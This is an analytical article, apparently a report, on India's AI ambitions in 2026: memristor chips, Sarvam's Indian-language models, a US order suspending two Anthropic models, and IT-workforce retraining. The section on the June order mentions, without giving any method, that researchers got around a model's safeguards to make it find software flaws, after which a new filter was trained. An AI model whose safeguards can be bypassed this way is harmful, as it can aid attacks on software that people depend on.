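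Data centres can fetch a parameter once and use it for many customers' requests, which reduces the work per request. A drone or a watch usually serves one user and can't do this, so it has more to gain from a different design.

The IISc team's design relies on memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them before. Because a memristor keeps its setting, it can store a number. The team places memristors at the crossings of a grid of wires, called a crossbar, and sets each one's conductance (how easily it lets current through) to represent one parameter. Input numbers go in as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and the currents in each column add up by themselves:

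I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

For example, two memristors in one column might have conductances of 3 and 4 millisiemens. If the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the currents are 0.3 and 0.8 milliamps, and the column delivers 1.1 milliamps. The crossbar has multiplied two pairs of numbers and added the results without fetching any parameter from a separate memory. All the columns do this at the same time.

itihaasa and IISc write that this takes a single step regardless of the size of the matrix. That holds only if the matrix fits in the crossbar. IISc's array has 64 rows and 64 columns, or 4,096 memristors, so at one parameter per memristor GPT-3 would need about 43 million of them. Its main advance is precision. Most memristors use metal oxides that switch somewhat randomly, whereas IISc's molecular film can hold about 16,500 distinct levels.

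According to the report, the technology is up to 460 times as energy-efficient as "powerful CPUs" and 220 times as efficient as "high-end GPUs". Sharma, Rath and colleagues calculated these figures in *Linear, symmetric, self-selecting 14-bit molecular memristors*. They used published component specifications to estimate that an optimised system, which they had not built, could perform 4.1 trillion operations per second per watt. They compared it with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both designs from 2014.

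Most of the advantage disappears against a newer chip. Nvidia rates the H100, released in 2022, at nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2.8 trillion per watt. The IISc estimate is only about one and a half times that per-watt figure. It assumes more precise arithmetic but leaves out the rest of a working chip, and a still more precise version of the design reached only 0.7 trillion per watt. By the team's figures, the crossbar would use only 2 milliwatts, while the amplifiers and converters that turn its currents back into digital numbers would use about 40. Larger crossbars should reduce the share of power used by the amplifiers and converters.

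### How long the chips might take

Goswami says that after the field's 17 years of work on memristors, "we are yet to see a product that comprehensively outperforms a CPU or GPU." Geoff Burr of IBM, which works on comparable crossbars, lists electrical noise, drift and differences between devices as key challenges, according to the chip industry association SEMI.

Goswami rates his team's technology at 7 or 8 on engineers' nine-point readiness scale, where 9 is a proven product. That seems generous, because although the crossbar works on a circuit board, in April the team had not yet combined it with a processor on one chip and was making the devices in a shared university cleanroom. The team planned to start a company in 2026 and, by the end of that year, to run YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images, on a single chip. YOLO is far smaller than a large language model. The team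 also needs software to translate models written for GPUs.

The chips would not be wholly Indian either. Bhat wants leading foundries abroad to handle large-scale manufacturing because India has no commercial plant for the large silicon wafers involved, although IISc's *Neuromorphic platform presents huge leap forward in computing efficiency* describes the goal as a "fully indigenous" chip. India would own the design and the materials, which is more than it owns of a GPU, but a foreign government could still interrupt production.

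Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys with Gopalakrishnan, would rather India stayed out of the race for advanced chips. He expects the value in AI to move to applications, according to IANS's *India Set to Lead AI Revolution Through Real-World Apps* (2026). Memristors will take a long time to arrive and GPUs keep improving in the meantime, which strengthens his case.

The best argument for low-power chips is that India doesn't need to beat Nvidia in data centres. A cheap chip that lets a crop sensor or heart monitor run a small model for months would be useful even if it could never train a large one. Gopalakrishnan also expects AI to develop over 30 to 50 years, which leaves time for a decade of research. These are good reasons to fund several low-power designs, but weaker reasons to bet on memristors in particular, especially as the World Economic Forum (2026) finds no single best way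 to compute inside memory.

Startups designing new hardware would need funding for the years before they have a product. In *India Has Talent and Data Diversity for AI Success*, Gopalakrishnan told Kariappa (2025) that venture capital arrives only once a product is ready for the market, but that money for the earlier stage was becoming available. The April report proposes that the IndiaAI Mission consider grants for these startups alongside its spending on GPUs. It suggests copying an American programme for small companies that gave several grants to the chip designer Qualcomm in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

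That request is the closest thing to a comment on the Mission from Gopalakrishnan's circle, and it appears in the body of the report, which he did not sign. He does not seem to have commented on the Mission directly. In his foreword, he asks for money for research projects and startups but does not name a government programme that should provide it.

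## Which models India should build, and who should build them, 2026

Gopalakrishnan told ANI on 18 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, that India could rank among the world's top three "in different aspects of AI", in remarks carried by Asianet Newsable. He thought India could be first in applications because it has so many developers and so many uses for the technology. He said India was developing multimodal and multilingual large language models, "very different from English-only models."

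The top-three claim is hard to test because he did not say which aspects he meant. India already ranked third by number of AI papers in the mid-2010s. His claim about applications is more specific and fits his 2023 advice to fine-tune existing models. Four months after the interview, a US government order cut Indians off from two of the best American models, and many people in India began asking why the country had none of its own.

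### What a multilingual model needs

The leading American models also answer in Hindi or Tamil, so an Indian model differs from them in degree. The difference starts with the training text, since the web has far less writing in most Indian languages than in English. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the Bengaluru startup trained its 105-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens and filled gaps with synthetic text, which is text written by another model.

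Synthetic text can provide algebra lessons in Tamil, but not words that are missing from every model's training data. IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra describes an NGO worker who speaks Ho, a tribal language. She was studying people who forage for mushrooms called "gein", and no translation model could help her find the Hindi word.

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, which engineers build from the most common letter sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "government" is a single token, while an Odia word breaks into many. If, for illustration, a tokeniser used an average of 1.3 tokens per English word and 5 per Odia word, a model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once, as Sarvam's can, would hold about 98,000 words of English but only 26,000 of Odia. An Odia speaker would also pay almost four times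 as much as an English speaker for an answer with the same number of words, and wait almost four times as long for it.

Sarvam built its tokeniser for all 22 of India's officially listed languages, which use 12 scripts. It also trained for Indian languages typed in Latin letters. Many Indians type this way, though formal text doesn't show it, so a model has to recognise the same Hindi word in two scripts.

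Speech is harder still. A voice assistant typically turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model and reads the answer aloud, so a mistake in the first step affects everything after it. Engineers measure these mistakes by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Sarvam's Saaras V3, trained on more than a million hours of audio, has an error rate of about 19% on ten major Indian languages, according to The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*. At that rate, a ten-word question would contain about two errors, which may be acceptable in casual conversation but not when one of them changes the size of a loan.

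### How good the Indian models are

Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch in India, on GPUs subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which many of the layers contain 128 small sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. About 10 billion parameters are active for each token, so the model is much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

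A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam's model that comes to about 8,600 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the figure for GPT-3. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed could do that in three weeks, for about Rs 7 crore at the average H100 bid in the government's scheme. Failed experiments, synthetic data, later training stages and salaries would multiply the cost. Even so, training a model of this class from scratch is no longer "prohibitive", as the 2023 paper described it.

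In Sarvam's own tests, the model beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size, on 13 of 14 benchmarks. But in an independent assessment from April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), it scored 18 on a general index, against 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI gives away. It did especially badly on difficult coding tasks (1.5%, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air), and when it couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

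That index tests English, which isn't Sarvam's main selling point. To test Indian languages, the company translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, each in two styles of script, for 4,840 questions in all. It used an American model, Google's Gemini 3, as the judge, and its own model won about 90% of head-to-head comparisons. Translated prompts can test how well a model writes Odia, but not whether it knows enough to answer the questions people in Odisha ask.

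Sarvam released an upgraded version of its 105B model on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A compressed version of Sarvam's model runs on a single GPU. Flash-Lite is Google's low-cost line, so India's best-known model now competes with the big American companies' cheap models but not with their best ones.

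BharatGen, a government-backed group of universities, has a multimodal model of 17 billion parameters for 22 Indian languages, according to Business Today (2026). Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model for work such as coding and cybersecurity, which its co-founder Vivek Raghavan says small models can't do.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter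 containing the order.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including users in the United States. Some Indian accounts wrongly described this as Anthropic blocking only users outside the country. Older Claude models stayed available throughout.

The order no longer applies. The government issued it in response to a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had been available only to selected partners, and approved American organisations regained access first.

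But US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An Indian company that builds a product on one American model now has to plan for losing access to that model overnight, perhaps for weeks.

### The post Gopalakrishnan shared

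The order set off an argument in India about who was to blame. Critics blamed the founders of Infosys, especially Nandan Nilekani. In 2024 he had said that India should not build "one more LLM" and should leave that to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley, according to Business Today's *Blaming Infosys, Murthy, Nandan is misplaced* (2026).

An X user called Piramal, who works on payment software for AI agents, defended the IT companies in a post. Gopalakrishnan shared it with the comment "Thanks for the right perspective" and added no arguments of his own, according to *Infosys Co-Founder Backs View on Why India Has Not Produced a ChatGPT*.

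Piramal's first argument is about capital. OpenAI and Anthropic can spend billions because technology giants back them, while TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCL are listed companies whose shareholders expect steady profits. He writes that if one of their chief executives cut dividends by 80% to buy 50,000 H100 chips for a speculative Indian model, the company's stock would fall 30% by noon.

Fifty thousand H100s is a lot for India. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year outlay of Rs 10,372 crore comes to about Rs 20.7 lakh (roughly $25,000) per chip, which would also have to cover servers, buildings, electricity and staff. Renting them at the scheme's average bid of Rs 140 per chip per hour would cost about Rs 6,100 crore a year, so the outlay would pay for 20 months and leave nothing for data, startups or training.

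Piramal's argument about money does not hold for Infosys, which could afford to rent the chips. Its net profit in one quarter of 2026 was Rs 7,823 crore, according to a headline in the Free Press Journal. At that rate, a year's rental would take about a fifth of annual profit. The Rs 18,000 crore share buyback Infosys announced in 2025 would have paid for almost three years. Piramal's argument does hold as a point about risk. Shareholders might still hate the idea, with good reason, because Infosys has no record of training large models and would be competing with firms that do little else.

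The second and third arguments are that the IT industry earns India more than $200 billion a year in foreign currency and directly employs over five million people. These are good reasons to appreciate IT companies, but weaker reasons for the companies to avoid AI research. If the rupee and the middle class depend so heavily on one industry, and AI can do part of its work, India has even more reason to want that industry to have something else to sell.

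Piramal's last argument is that Indian firms have the skills to connect complicated systems and adapt models to a client's data. He compares them to construction crews, who make steadier money than steelmakers. Gopalakrishnan made a similar point in Republic World's *Watch Out For The Next 5 Years* (2026), where he said AI was already improving personal productivity but that connecting it to companies' core systems takes time. IT services companies sell that integration work. TCS has already agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for clients.

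The comparison is flawed because steel doesn't put up buildings, whereas AI models increasingly write and connect software. Model makers can therefore take over some of the integrators' work. Integrators do have the advantage of being able to switch suppliers. During the June shutdown, TCS staff could have used an older Claude model or a competitor's.

### Whether companies should build, and whether India should

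Most of the post is about whether IT services companies should build frontier models, which compete with the world's best. Thirumalai, a startup founder, made the same defence by saying that nobody in America blames IBM, Accenture or Deloitte for not building an LLM, according to Business Today (2026). IBM is an odd example because it does train its own language models, including the small one praised in Gopalakrishnan's 2023 paper. But the general point is fair, since America's frontier models came from specialised labs and internet companies, not consultancies.

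That leaves open whether India should have such models, which a government, a university group or a startup could build without Infosys. Piramal suggests that India's biggest opportunity may lie in using models, and Gopalakrishnan's endorsement presumably covers that too. But his endorsement doesn't show that he opposes public money for Indian models, especially as he had spoken approvingly of such models in February and called for foundational technologies in 2025.

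Nilekani gives the clearest case against joining the race. In August he said that infrastructure, including larger models, "eventually gets commoditised" and that India can become the world's capital of AI uses, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). In October he added that AI would not be a winner-take-all market and that nobody could keep the technology to themselves, as IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reported.

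The June episode partly supports him. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no government can switch off a copy already running in Bengaluru. Sarvam now hosts other developers' open models in India, including Chinese ones, on GPUs it obtained without government support. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, considers whether this means India has missed its chance and takes an optimistic view.

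The best reply to Nilekani is that a downloaded model goes out of date. If its developer stops publishing new versions, its users fall behind, and they haven't learned how to train a successor. N. Dayasindhu, the itihaasa chief executive who co-wrote the 2023 paper, made a version of this argument well before the June order. He and Rishikesha Krishnan (not the IT ministry's secretary) warn in *We need to Replicate Aadhaar Experience in Foundational AI* that the United States and China may restrict access, and they ask for a national team to build general-purpose models that India can test against the world's best. They think a national mission would attract Indian experts from abroad, as Aadhaar and UPI drew on volunteers.

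Aadhaar is an imperfect comparison because India had to build an identity system once and then maintain it, while a general-purpose model needs replacing every year or so, usually at greater cost. Aadhaar also had no foreign competitor that was better and free to download.

Raghavan put the case for Indian models more sharply at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. He said Indians send their data abroad and buy back intelligence, much as colonial India exported cotton and imported cloth, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan has a commercial interest in this argument, since he sells an alternative to foreign models. His point about dependence doesn't rely on the cotton comparison, which is loose because a question typed into ChatGPT is not used up and many business contracts forbid the provider from training on customers'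 data.

Other advocates of building at home put other technologies ahead of an Indian ChatGPT. After the June order, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, declared that "globalisation is dead". The Free Press Journal reported that he regards AI as the tip of a pyramid of chips, precision parts and industrial software, and says most of those capabilities cost far less than AI. He wants the government to publish a yearly ranking of India's abilities in 100 critical technologies.

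In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) of the think tank Carnegie India argues that India should make something the AI powers need, so that cutting India off would hurt them too. His main candidate is advanced packaging, which places memory and processors close together in one unit. Parts of this work use older manufacturing methods that India could master, and American export controls mostly apply to other technology. But packaging gives India leverage only if customers can't easily get it elsewhere, and becoming that good could take decades. Bhandari's own example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines and began its research consortium for the most advanced ones in 1998.

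Sarvam's costs suggest a middle course. Training a mid-sized model from scratch is now cheap enough for India to keep several teams in practice, and India can use open foreign models for what those teams can't yet do. This would protect India from a sudden cutoff and serve languages that foreign companies neglect, at a small fraction of the price of 50,000 H100s, though it wouldn't put India at the frontier. Gopalakrishnan's comments in February are compatible with this plan, but he hasn't said how large India's models should be.

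### Reviewing AI's code, and retraining 5.5 million people

At the same Bengaluru summit, on 17 November, Gopalakrishnan said engineers should learn to review, debug and certify AI-written software, because it can contain errors, security holes and unintended entry points, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Impact On IT Jobs*, which paraphrases him throughout. He said employers could test graduates by showing them an AI-written program and asking whether it was fit to use. He thought reviewing code took deeper knowledge than generating it. He also expected outsourcing to last, because a firm like TCS has seen how dozens of banks or insurers work, while a client knows only its own operations.

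The hiring test is a good idea and easy to adopt. But the argument is incomplete as a forecast about jobs, because engineers have usually learned to judge code by writing a lot of it in junior jobs, which are the ones at risk. In his December lecture on AI and routine coding, Narayana Murthy also said that mass hiring might not return soon, according to Oneindia's *AI To Hit India's IT Fresher Jobs* (2026). If companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of engineers who can review code.

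AI can review code too. In Anthropic's account of the June episode, one model after another found the same security flaws. Certification work may last longer than bug-hunting, because a bank will want a person or a company to hold responsible when its payments fail. But certification would probably need far fewer people.

In October 2025 Gopalakrishnan said that 5.5 million IT professionals needed retraining and that AI could raise output two to five times, Oberoi reported. If it does, the industry must sell two to five times as much work to keep everyone employed. Infosys's revenue grew 10.7% over the year to the autumn of 2026, a rate at which it would double in about seven years and grow fivefold in about sixteen. Some of that growth probably reflects a weaker rupee, because the company had forecast only 1.5% to 3.5% at the start of the year. If the productivity gains arrive within two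 or three years, sales won't grow fast enough to save all the jobs.

Gopalakrishnan answers with the history of Indian banking. He told Republic World that bank workers went on strike against computers in 1985, when Indian banks employed around 11 lakh people (1.1 million), and that they now probably employ 30 to 40 lakh in an industry 50 to 100 times bigger. He stressed that these numbers were only indicative. By his figures, though, each employee now handles at least about 14 times as much business. Jobs grew because demand for banking grew faster than productivity, over four decades, in a country where many people had no account. IT services companies, by contrast, depend on foreign clients who already buy a great deal of software.

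Some evidence supports his view that work will change rather than vanish. According to Business Standard's *Kyndryl delivery head says AI is creating new deep-domain engineering roles* (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl said that AI agents were taking over routine tasks while engineers moved to redesigning processes and learning clients' businesses. But an employer has reasons to describe the change that way, and the existence of new kinds of roles doesn't show how many there will be. Some of the jobs Gopalakrishnan suggested for displaced clerical workers also look insecure. One was data annotation, and Sarvam already uses AI models to label its training prompts.

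Retraining on the scale he described has barely begun. Karnataka announced an AI skills programme for 63,200 students and professionals at the November summit, according to BioSpectrum's *Karnataka announces AI skilling programme for 63,200 students and professionals*. Reaching 5.5 million people would take 87 programmes of that size, though companies will train many of their own staff.
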